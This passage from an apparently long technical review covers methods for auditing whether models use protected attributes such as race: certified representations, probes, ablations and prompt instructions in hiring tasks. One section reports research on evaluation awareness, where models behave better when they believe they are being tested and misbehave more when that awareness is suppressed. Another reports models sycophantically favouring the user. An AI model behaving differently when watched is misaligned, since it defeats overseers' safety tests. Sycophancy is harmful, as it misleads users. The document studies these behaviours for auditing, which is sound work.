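The auditor estimates these percentages from a sample, so the certificate needs a margin of error. With 10,000 people in each group, a standard inequality for estimated proportions raises the limit from 10 to 13.3 points, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 leaves, the same inequality would add about 37 points, making the certificate almost useless. This calculation is cruder than the procedure in *FARE*, but it shows why the number of possible outputs matters. Jovanović and Balunović report certified limits that are often comparable to the gaps earlier methods showed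 in ordinary tests. The erasers discussed above output vectors of continuous numbers, so two people almost never share a representation, and an auditor cannot simply count how many members of each group receive each one.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) also seeks guarantees that hold for every later model. It focuses on yes-or-no tasks and the overall gap between groups. Limiting that gap does not rule out unequal treatment of equally qualified people, as the exclusive-or example shows. A certificate computed from a sample assumes that the sample represents the people the model will judge, that the group labels are correct, and that nobody changes the encoder afterwards.

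The later classifier must also receive only the certified representation. This is difficult to ensure in a language model, which computes a separate vector at each position in the text and combines them in later layers. When an intervention alters a vector in an earlier layer, later layers partly undo the change by drawing on positions it did not touch. Simai and colleagues therefore intervened at the model's final layer.

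## Testing whether the model uses what it encodes

A recovery test can show that a representation still contains the forbidden consideration, but the model may never use that information in its decisions. Researchers in medical imaging have disagreed about whether recovering the information is evidence that a model uses it. "Reading race" found that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which expert radiologists apparently cannot do. The researchers also froze networks trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race from their features. The new layer could predict race, and the researchers concluded that disease detectors were likely to use racial cues in their decisions.

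Glocker, Jones and colleagues disputed that inference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021). They ran the same test on four networks, two of which had never been trained on X-rays.

| Network that supplied the features | AUC for race, across three groups |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
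| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.67–0.75 |

The network trained on photographs cannot have learned to diagnose patients by race, yet its features predicted race about as well as the disease detector's features did. X-rays contain information about race, and even a random transformation of the image preserves some of it.

A network can encode race without using it. For example, suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are independent and have equal variance. The disease score is x₁ + x₂, and race depends on x₁ − x₂. A probe can read race perfectly, but the covariance between the sum and the difference is Var(x₁) − Var(x₂) = 0, so the score is uncorrelated with the difference that reveals race.

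To test whether the disease detector used race, Glocker and colleagues plotted its features and outputs for a test set resampled to give the racial groups similar ages and disease rates. The plots showed a visible pattern for age, but not for race or sex. Statistical tests still found some associations with race. The output for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) was shifted for Black patients, and the model was worse at detecting the condition in them. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race, but warned that their plots could miss weak relationships.

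To find out whether the model uses race, the auditor has to change the model's internal state and see whether its decisions change. A probe cannot show this. Neither can a shift in output without that intervention, because the shift might come from race or from something associated with it, such as errors in the diagnostic labels.

### The basic experiment

In an *ablation*, the auditor removes a direction or component from the model's activations, for instance with the same projection that erasers use. The auditor runs the model on the same inputs with and without the ablation and compares the decisions. In the two-feature example, removing the race direction replaces both features with their average. Their sum, and therefore the disease score, stays the same. If the score had been x₁ alone, it would have changed.

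The comparison should focus on the gap that the rule forbids rather than the number of decisions that change, because an ablation that lowers every applicant's score by the same amount could change many decisions without showing that the model treats the groups differently. Karvonen and Marks, for example, measured the gap between candidates.

Any damage to the activations can change a model's output, so the auditor also needs controls. The usual control removes random directions, but it is weak. A random direction in n dimensions contains on average only 1/n of a vector's squared length, or about 0.02% with 4,096 dimensions. A direction that encodes a real concept often contains far more, so removing it disturbs the model more even if the concept is irrelevant to the decision. A stricter control removes directions that encode unrelated concepts and contain a similar share of the squared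 length.

### When the ablation removes too much

*Amnesic probing*, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies this experiment to language models. The researcher uses iterative nullspace projection to erase a property, such as part of speech, from the model's representations, then measures how much the model's predictions change. If the predictions change more than they do after a comparable random erasure, the researcher infers that the model was using the property.

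The main objection is that erasing a property also removes whatever is correlated with it. In the earlier hiring example, the model scores people only on whether they are qualified, but erasing the group also removes the difference between the groups' average scores. This changes the model's decisions, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that it had been using group membership. A random control doesn't prevent this mistake, because random directions are not correlated with qualifications.

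*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this problem for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Earlier researchers had suppressed this awareness and found that models then refused fewer harmful requests, which suggested that the models were behaving well partly because they thought they were being tested.

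Feng and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for mentions of a test in QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning. They compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mentioned a test with its activity in the other sentences of the same reasoning. They then took the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most and fixed each at its average value in the other sentences. In the main experiments, which also included versions of another model, this reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test to at most 1.4%, from between 12.6% and 51.8%. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

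QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests after the intervention, even in responses that would not have mentioned a test. The loss of the written mentions explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. A larger part occurred because the neurons' outputs pointed partly along the direction that the model uses to refuse. When the researchers kept that component and suppressed the rest, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of testing remained rare.

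So about half of the apparent effect of evaluation awareness came from directly removing part of the refusal mechanism. If the two shares do not overlap, about 40–46% of the fall remains. This remainder could reflect awareness the model did not verbalize, or information about refusal outside the one direction the researchers preserved.

The study also shows why the size of a control's effect matters. Fixing 30,000 neurons related to evaluation lowered a probe's score for unspoken awareness by 1.98 before the model began to reason. Fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the drop did not depend on choosing neurons related to evaluation.

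### When the probe edits the wrong copy

Redundancy causes the opposite error. In the toy model, ablating one of the three copies of A reduces the gap between the groups' interview rates only from 94.4 to 80 percentage points, if the model breaks tied votes at random. An auditor who knew of only one copy would attribute 14.4 points of the gap to A, although A accounts for all of it.

It is also possible for an ablation to have no effect at all. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe a model whose representation consists of two identical copies of a sentence's grammatical structure:

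z = [s, s]

The later layers read only the first copy. A probe trained to predict the structure from z can use either copy. Suppose it uses only the second. The researcher then edits z until the probe predicts a different structure. This changes only the second copy, so the model's output stays the same, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not use grammar.

Tucker and colleagues studied versions of BERT to see whether real models store grammar redundantly. They split each word's 768-number vector into halves and estimated how much information each half contained about the word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The figures are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the last column adds the estimates for the two halves and subtracts the estimate for the whole vector.

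| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Whole vector | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Trained to answer questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Trained to judge whether one sentence implies another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In the original BERT, either half of the vector alone provides most of the information in the whole. The researchers split the vector at its midpoint, which is an arbitrary boundary, so the information is probably spread widely rather than stored in exactly two places. The estimates come from a trained network and are lower bounds, so the true overlap would be smaller if the network missed more of the information in the whole vector than in the halves.

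Their solution is the *dropout probe*. During training, a random share of the probe's inputs is set to zero in each batch, so the probe cannot depend on any one copy. A linear probe shows why this works. Suppose it predicts a value x from two identical copies of x, with weights w₁ and w₂. Without dropout, any weights that add up to 1 are equally good, including 0 and 1. If each input is dropped with probability α and the remaining inputs are scaled up to compensate, the expected squared error is

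(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²x² + [α/(1 − α)](w₁² + w₂²)x²

For a given total weight, the second term is smallest when the two weights are equal, so the probe uses both copies and an edit based on it changes both.

Tucker and colleagues tested this on ambiguous sentences. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", the missing word is "were" if "the girl and the dog" is a single phrase, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They edited BERT's representations towards one reading and checked whether its predictions changed to match. Edits made using ordinary probes of grammatical depth had little or no effect, but those made using probes that dropped 40% of their inputs had much larger effects.

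The result for the question-answering model matters more to an auditor, because an earlier study had found no evidence that this model used grammar. Dropout probes revealed larger effects than ordinary probes on all three sets of ambiguous questions. In a further test, the researchers edited the representations towards the correct grammatical structure, and the model answered difficult questions more accurately. This gain is stronger evidence that the model uses grammar than a loss of accuracy would be, because general damage to a model rarely improves its performance.

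The dropout probes were also worse than ordinary probes at predicting grammar, so an auditor should not choose a probe for ablation by accuracy alone. Combining very high dropout with large edits made the question-answering model less accurate, perhaps because the edited vectors no longer resembled those it normally produces.

For the models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, even dropout probes never shifted predictions by more than one percentage point on the ambiguous sentences. Tucker and colleagues found no evidence that these models used grammar. But the models answered "implies" to every question in that set, so their predictions may have been too one-sided for an edit to reveal anything. On a second set, the researchers edited towards the correct structure, but one model was already 99% accurate and had almost no room to improve. Editing towards the wrong structure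 would have been more informative.

### When later layers rebuild what was removed

Even if an ablation removes every copy at one layer, later layers may reconstruct the information from elsewhere. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, observed this in Ouro-2.6B, a language model that passes its input through the same 48 layers four times. For each word, they estimated the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word. They then removed the direction for a concept that a question depended on and counted how many correct answers stayed correct.

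| Removed from Ouro | Where | Answers still correct |
|---|---|---|
| One concept direction | Second loop only | 42 of 42 |
| One concept direction | Second, third and fourth loops | 71% |
| Ten directions | Second loop only | 6 of 42 |

Removing one direction in the second loop made the concept appear irrelevant, but removing it in every remaining loop showed that the concept mattered. Wang and Reid conclude that the later loops recompute the concept from the rest of the context and can restore a single missing direction but not all ten.

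They also tried replacing one concept with another to see whether the answer would change to match. This worked in 38% of trials when they made the replacement in all three later loops, but in only 21% when they made it in the second loop alone and 25% when they made it in the fourth alone. Intervening only in the second loop was often too early for the change to last. In the failed trials, the new answer typically rose to seventh place among the model's candidate words at the end of that loop, but fell to 44th by the end of the fourth, when the original answer was back in first place. If they waited until the fourth loop to intervene, it was often too late, because the original answer was already in first place and the replacement was usually not strong enough to displace it.

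Ablating the ten directions probably removed other information that the model needed, so the drop to 6 of 42 doesn't show that the concept had ten copies. Wang and Reid chose the ten directions that best reconstructed each activation vector, not ten that encoded the same concept. When they removed ten directions for random words instead, 87–97% of answers survived across the three models they tested. This control rules out the number of directions as the explanation, but not the loss of other information, because random words probably account for less of the activations.

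A second looped model, Huginn, had a different weakness, which was that the directions were accurate for only about two repetitions. An edit made in one part of the model had therefore lost its meaning a few steps later. Removing one direction near the end of the model's 16 repetitions had the same effect as removing it throughout, leaving 17 of 28 answers intact either way. But removing ten directions somewhat earlier left 27 of 28 intact, even though the model still held the content at that point. An auditor who sees no effect may have removed the wrong direction for that layer.

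Most language models are not looped, and reconstruction may be weaker in them. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model, 72% of answers survived the removal of one direction and 64% the removal of ten. But ordinary models can also partly undo an edit, which is why Simai and colleagues intervened at the final layer.

### Does good behaviour depend on believing it is a test?

Developers already use these methods to check their safety evaluations. If a model behaves well only because it represents its situation as a test, suppressing that representation should make it behave worse. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an early result with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features that represent fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less often and misbehave more.

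Anthropic ran a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported it in the model's April 2026 system card. The researchers built three vectors by subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for a matched set. The contrasts were between an agent that recognises a test and one that doesn't, between monitored and unmonitored outputs, and between an agent that behaves differently when observed and one that doesn't. As controls, they used vectors from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

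They subtracted these vectors at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of the activations in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest setting that did not produce strange or broken output. In simulated conversations designed to elicit misconduct, the model then talked less about testing and showed moderately more misaligned behaviour. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to cause harm. Deception increased slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the vectors subtracted, the model misbehaved less than the unmodified Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

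A moderate increase does not show that good behaviour depends only moderately on evaluation awareness. One reason is that this awareness may be encoded redundantly. The charts in the system card show the effect of each vector separately, so any awareness the other directions carried was still available. Subtracting a fixed vector also moves the activations for tests and for real use by the same amount. This leaves the difference between them unchanged at the point where the vector is applied, so later layers may still be able to tell them apart.

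An average can also hide larger effects. In a separate analysis of Mythos Preview's simulated conversations, 71.3% showed no unspoken evaluation awareness. If inhibition matters only in the remaining conversations, the average effect is less than a third of the effect there. Different kinds of awareness may also have opposite effects, so suppressing both could leave the average almost unchanged. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the prompt was a test of ability than when it reasoned that the prompt was a test of safety.

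On the other hand, the effect could be too large because the vectors may directly weaken refusal, the problem Feng and colleagues found. Cooperation with misuse increased most, as would be expected if the tendency to refuse were weaker. The measured increase is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on how much the model's good behaviour depends on thinking it is in a test.

A newer experiment makes the controls look more important. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used three awareness vectors and five control vectors, at a strength of only 0.01. The vector for behaving differently when observed significantly reduced talk of testing and increased misaligned behaviour. The monitoring vector increased misaligned behaviour without significantly reducing talk of testing, and the third vector's effects were no larger than the noise in the controls.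 The control vectors' effects on misaligned behaviour were "of comparable or smaller magnitude" relative to that of the strongest awareness vector.

With so few controls, this is weak evidence that awareness in particular caused the misbehaviour. Even if none of the eight vectors had any special effect, there would be a three-in-eight chance that an awareness vector had the largest effect. The reduction in talk of testing is more convincing, since the controls did not consistently move it in either direction. Anthropic also acknowledges that one awareness vector may make the model friendlier and more conversational, and that some confounding of this kind is probably unavoidable.

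The vectors may also capture only part of the model's awareness. Anthropic's measures of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 correlated only weakly with one another. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it recognised an evaluation. None of the ten linear probes they built from the original model reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. If a probe cannot detect the awareness, ablating the probe's direction may leave most of it in place.

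An auditor can test whether an intervention can work by trying it on a model known to use the information. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (annotations in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made it behave during evaluations as it would in deployment. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams tested a narrower intervention on similar models, resampling the written reasoning until no detectable mention of evaluation remained. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluations, and another 65.3 points more often. Removing the written mention did not stop the models from responding to other copies of the information.

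### Choosing the width, layers and controls

1. Choose the outcome before running the ablation. It should be the gap that the rule forbids, such as the difference between two groups' interview rates or between behaviour in tests and in real use. Check that the model's answers vary enough for this gap to change.
2. Find directions with several methods, including a dropout probe, using data that plays no part in the final comparison. Remove all of these directions together.
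3. Increase the number of directions in steps and report the effect at each step. Continue until newly trained probes, including nonlinear ones, can no longer recover the consideration. Don't stop just because the effect has levelled off.
4. Start at the first layer where a probe can detect the consideration and ablate at every later layer and text position. Fit the directions separately for each layer, using activations that already include the earlier edits. Then ablate one layer at a time. If only the full ablation has an effect, later layers are probably rebuilding what the narrower ones remove.
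5. Match the controls to the ablation in number of directions, layers and size of the change to the activations. Use at least 19 of them, so that a single ablation with no special effect would exceed them all only one time in 20. Include unrelated concepts as well as random directions.
6. Repeat the ablation while preserving the directions for permitted features, and for the behaviour itself if it has one, as refusal does. If the effect disappears, the model may have been using the permitted features instead. If the permitted and forbidden directions nearly coincide, the test cannot separate them.
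7. Run the same procedure on a copy of the model trained to rely on the consideration. If the ablation does not change that copy's behaviour, a null result on the original model means little. Success on the copy is only a minimum requirement, because training may have given it a simpler and more easily removed form of reliance.
8. Report a null result with a margin of error. If all 42 answers in a random sample stay the same, the true rate of change could still be as high as 6.9%, with 95% confidence, and this limit applies only to the directions and layers that the auditor ablated.

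## Instructing a language model to disregard the consideration

An employer who rents access to a language model usually can't edit its activations or retrain it, but can add a sentence to the prompt telling it not to consider race. Unlike redaction or erasure, the instruction removes no information. The applicant's race, or the name that reveals it, stays in the input, and the model has to reach the decision it would have made without that information.

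People are bad at disregarding what they know. In studies of hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out misjudge what they would have predicted beforehand, even when researchers tell them to correct for it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models do better.

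Tests of inputs and representations can't check whether a model follows an instruction to disregard race, because the instruction is about whether the model uses race. A probe may find race in the model's activations whether or not the model obeys. The auditor has to compare four of the model's decisions instead. Below, x is the rest of the application and a is the applicant's race.

| | Race stated | Race removed |
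|---|---|---|
| No instruction | D(x, a) | D(x) |
| Instruction to ignore race | D*(x, a) | D*(x) |

The *blind baseline* D(x) is the decision the same model gives when the information is missing. Obedience could mean that the model's decision D*(x, a) is the same for every race, or that it also equals D(x). The second standard implies the first, but a model can give the same decision for every race and still be far from its blind baseline.

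### An encouraging start

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin and colleagues had a language model write 70 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as a loan application. They varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts. One instruction told the model it was really important that demographic characteristics not influence the decision. According to Karvonen and Marks, instructions like this reduced bias in these simple tasks, and a second 2023 study found the same with real résumés.

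Christian and Mazor later found flaws in the scenarios. In two of them, "no" was the favourable answer; one asked whether to suspend someone's account. In another, the stated gender belonged to a therapist and the stated race to the patient. The wording also varied with the group. One prompt described a Black military recruit as "this young woman, while young", and the version for a white recruit left out "while young". A difference between two answers could therefore come from the model that wrote the prompts or from the model under test. These flaws make the size of the original bias hard to interpret, but they don't explain why an instruction would shrink the differences.

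### Closer to each other, further from blind

Christian and Mazor turned 65 of the scenarios into templates in which only race, gender and the associated grammar varied. Four races and two genders gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts, which left out race and gender and used the pronoun "they", provided the blind baseline. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They measured each response as the log odds of "yes" against "no", then calculated how far responses were, on average, from the blind response to the same scenario.

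| Instruction | Qwen: distance from blind | GPT-4.1: distance from blind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blind answers. If a blind model gave "yes" a probability of 50%, a shift of 1.34 towards "yes" would raise that to 79%, and a shift of 2.49 would raise it to 92%. The same shift might not change the decision if the blind model was almost certain, so these distances don't directly show how many decisions changed.

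Yet the average bias between groups mostly fell. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them. A single scenario with two groups shows how a model can become less biased while its answers move further from its blind baseline.

| | Log odds, A = 1 | Log odds, A = 0 | Gap | Distance from blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
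| Blind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A stated | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| A stated, with instruction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The instruction closes the gap entirely, but by making the model answer yes 92% of the time for everyone, when the blind model would have answered yes half the time. Something similar happened in Christian and Mazor's experiment, where both models were more likely to answer yes when told to ignore race and gender than when blind to them.

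Averaging across many scenarios can also hide reversals in bias, because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67, but favoured women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender. Qwen shifted the opposite way, from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 after it was told not to discriminate. In both cases, the new bias was larger than the original.

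The distances may overstate how badly the models failed to ignore race, because the 65 blind prompts appear to have carried no instruction. The distance from blind has two parts:

D*(x, a) − D(x) = [D*(x, a) − D*(x)] + [D*(x) − D(x)]

The first bracket is the effect of stating race to a model that has been given the instruction. The second is the effect of the instruction when the prompt doesn't state race. The instruction might change decisions even then, because a sentence about discrimination might make the model more lenient towards everyone, and asking what it "would have" decided is different from asking what it decides. An auditor can separate the two effects by also adding the instruction to the prompts that don't state race.

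Which part matters depends on the rule. A ban on racial discrimination concerns the first part, particularly whether it varies with race. A bank would also care about the second part, because a fairness instruction that makes the model approve many more loans is expensive even if it treats every group alike.

### Asking a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor next gave the models the redacted scenario along with the original. They told each model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, supplied the correct rewrite as if the model had produced it, and asked the model to answer as though it had never seen the original. Race and gender no longer significantly predicted the answers, but the answers still differed from those the models gave when they saw only the redacted scenario. This distance from blind was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, well above the figures with no instruction.

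Unlike a person, a language model can send the question to a copy of itself that never received the information. Christian and Mazor call this *self-blinding*. They gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy and returns its answer.

The models rarely used the tool and often used it badly. Qwen called its copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24% of the time when told to ignore race and gender. They almost never called their copies when told not to discriminate. GPT-4.1's calls never stated the person's race or gender outright, but under the "ignore" instruction, 33% of its calls and 78% of Qwen's contained a gendered pronoun. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question.

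The researchers therefore tested the second half of the process separately. They showed each model a conversation in which it had already sent a correctly redacted prompt and received a yes or no from its copy. Both models mostly adopted the copy's answer. Their responses were then closer to the blind baseline than with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. This result applies to self-blinding with good redaction, which neither model could reliably produce itself.

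A second experiment gives a reason not to let the informed model make the final decision. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, and varied which side the user claimed as their own. Both models strongly favoured the user. An instruction not to be sycophantic had little effect on Qwen and made GPT-4.1 favour the other party. When the models received the answer of a copy that hadn't been told which side was the user's, the bias shrank but didn't vanish. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

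Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That seems too strong, because a model could follow its copy less often just because the copy's answer conflicted with its own biased first inclination. Either way, the user's identity influenced the final answer. An employer can avoid this by taking the blinded copy's decision as final. Self-blinding then becomes ordinary input removal, with the model doing the redaction.

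*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a similar comparison for auditing. One model rewrites a conversation to remove identity markers, flattery, signs of status and other pressures, while keeping whatever is relevant to the answer. A fresh instance of the audited model then answers the rewritten conversation, and the pipeline compares its reply with the original. Because the rewriting model selects which information the decision may use, someone must check that selection.

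Some considerations have no practical blind version. An auditor can delete a sentence saying that a conversation is a test, but if the whole situation looks artificial, the auditor may be unable to remove every sign of testing without changing the task.

### What realistic detail does to an instruction

The early studies used short prompts with little context. Karvonen and Marks tested whether instructions still worked in a more realistic hiring setting. They used four anti-bias instructions: a brief reminder of the law, a longer warning about legal consequences taken from Tamkin and colleagues, a request to check for hidden assumptions, and a detailed statement of equity principles. In the simple setting, the racial gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, was below two percentage points for all four open models.

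They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the settings, the largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the instructions, and 15 points for a single combination of model, context and instruction. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

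Small changes to the task had large and unpredictable effects. When the commercial models had to reason in writing before deciding, the gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the preference for Black and female candidates came from praise for diversity in Meta's description of its culture, but the preference stayed about the same size when they deleted every such phrase.

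All these prompts told the model not to discriminate, but the instructions did not prevent the gaps. They may still have reduced them, since the results don't show how large the gaps would have been without the instructions. But an employer who had tested an instruction only in the simple setting would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the realistic one.

### Does editing achieve what the instruction asks?

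Karvonen and Marks also tried affine editing, the erasure method that moves everyone's activations to the midpoint between two groups, at every layer and text position in the four open models. It reduced the gaps to under one percentage point in most settings and under 2.5 in all of them, including the test in which a college was the only signal of race. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit didn't equalise the groups by accepting or rejecting everyone.

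This is good evidence that the edited models were insensitive to the names and colleges in the test, but it is harder to tell whether they had stopped relying on race. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It counts information as influential if removing it changes the model's answer. By that definition, information that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence, although the model may have relied on it. In the toy model's majority vote, for example, flipping one of three agreeing copies doesn't change the outcome.

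The college result is the strongest evidence that the edited model does not rely on race. Karvonen and Marks derived the race direction from the synthetic scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, where the signals were explicit, yet the edit based on it neutralised the effect of colleges in real résumés. The edit therefore worked on a signal of race that they had not used to build it. If the model converts names and colleges into one internal representation of race before deciding, the same edit should work for postcodes and hobbies.

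But one successful transfer, with four colleges, covers few of the possible signals. The researchers compared only Black with white and men with women. An edit along one direction per attribute also leaves any nonlinear trace in place. A stronger test would hold out whole kinds of signal, fitting the edit on names and then trying it on colleges, hobbies, languages and postcodes, first one at a time and then together. Each held-out kind that the edit neutralises would make it less likely that the model relies on some untested kind.

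### When an instruction rejects everyone

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with both approaches. They tested two small open models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applications in which only the name indicated race. To measure bias, they gave each model Asian, Black, Latino and white versions of each application and took the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions. The bias score is the average of these standard deviations multiplied by 100, so it ranges from 0, if race never changes a decision, to 50.

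The table shows the results for university admissions, with the change in the acceptance rate in percentage points.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Gemma: bias | Gemma: acceptance | LLaMA: bias | LLaMA: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | – | 14.2 | – |
| Do not discriminate | 19.6 | −25 | 0.9 | +47 |
| The same, because it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | −13 | 0.1 | +48 |
| It is very important that race has no influence | 5.5 | −52 | 0.0 | +48 |
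| We do not support affirmative action | 0.0 | −55 | 16.5 | +28 |

Telling Gemma not to discriminate made it more biased, and in the hiring task the same instruction more than doubled its bias score. The scores of zero are no better, because the models reached them by giving every applicant the same answer. Gemma's acceptance rate fell 55 points from 55%, so it rejected everybody, while LLaMA accepted everybody. A model that does this passes any paired test, however many signals the auditor changes. An audit of an instruction should therefore report the acceptance rate and the distance from the blind baseline as well as the gap.

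Nguyen and Tan then looked for the part of each model's activations that encoded race. For pairs of applicants, they copied part of the first applicant's activations into the second's, and adjusted which part they copied until the model decided as if the second applicant had the first one's name. In Gemma, a subspace of 500 dimensions out of 2,048 worked best. When they replaced each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over all races, the bias score for admissions fell from 13.5 to 5.8, and acceptance rose by only 5 points. In the hiring task, the bias score fell from 8.6 to 5.3.

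The edit transferred poorly. The subspace found for admissions did reduce bias in hiring, from 7.3 to 2.7. But when the same admissions information appeared as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the application stated race outright, editing the subspace worked no better than averaging the whole layer.

Several things could explain why this result is so different from Karvonen and Marks's. Their models were much larger and may represent race more consistently. They also edited every layer and position along a single direction for race, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at one layer and one position, which is more likely to disturb other information. An auditor can't assume that either result applies to a new model or template, and has to repeat the test whenever the prompt changes.

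### Hiring studies from 2026

An instruction that names the proxy can fail too. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. The models scored candidates from 1 to 10, and those with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name.

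The advantage for women's names fell to 0.14 points, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Within the margin of error, the reduction could be as large as 0.07 points, or about two fifths of the effect. The instruction may therefore have helped a little, but it clearly didn't remove the bias. In Llama 3.3 70B, the bias was larger with the instruction than without it. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, and a different one might work better.

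Replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost all of the effect. This was inevitable because the male and female versions of each prompt were then identical. Deleting names from real résumés would achieve less, since men's and women's résumés differ in other ways too. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder.

Appeals to values have a mixed record as well. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis on models of that period and earlier, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. Adding a line about upholding the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion didn't consistently reduce gender differences in hiring, ratings or pay. Asking the models for reasons didn't either, and it made them up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Tan and colleagues likewise found that asking for a rationale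 reduced bias in some models and increased it in others.

One possible reason these instructions work poorly is that *alignment training*, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human norms, also changes how it treats demographic groups. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten aligned models with their pre-alignment versions. Each model chose between two candidates at a time for 177 American occupations, using résumés that stated gender, race and disability. Across all the study's 20 aligned models, the odds of selection were 13% higher for women than for otherwise identical men, 8% higher for Black than for white candidates, and 6% lower for disabled candidates.

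In the matched models, alignment training increased the advantage of women by 396% and of Black candidates by 413%, and the disadvantage of disabled candidates by 152%. But the unaligned models chose almost at random, and alignment also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, race and gender therefore gained a moderate amount of weight and disability lost some. An employer would still see larger differences between groups in the aligned model's decisions.

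Wang and colleagues link the different treatment of disability to the training data. In the safety examples used to align Olmo 3, an open model, content advocating equal standing for disabled people was 34% less common than equivalent content about gender and 40% less common than equivalent content about race. If the models learned to favour certain groups from examples about fairness, adding a sentence about fairness to the prompt might well strengthen that tendency. This is speculative, but it would fit the consistent direction of the bias Karvonen and Marks found.

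Alignment may also make models' biases more alike. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that the correlation between different models' demographic biases rose by 0.092 after post-training, which includes alignment. A second company's model is therefore a less independent check on the first company's model than it might seem. However, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates across demographic groups in a similar task.

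### Newer models and random variation

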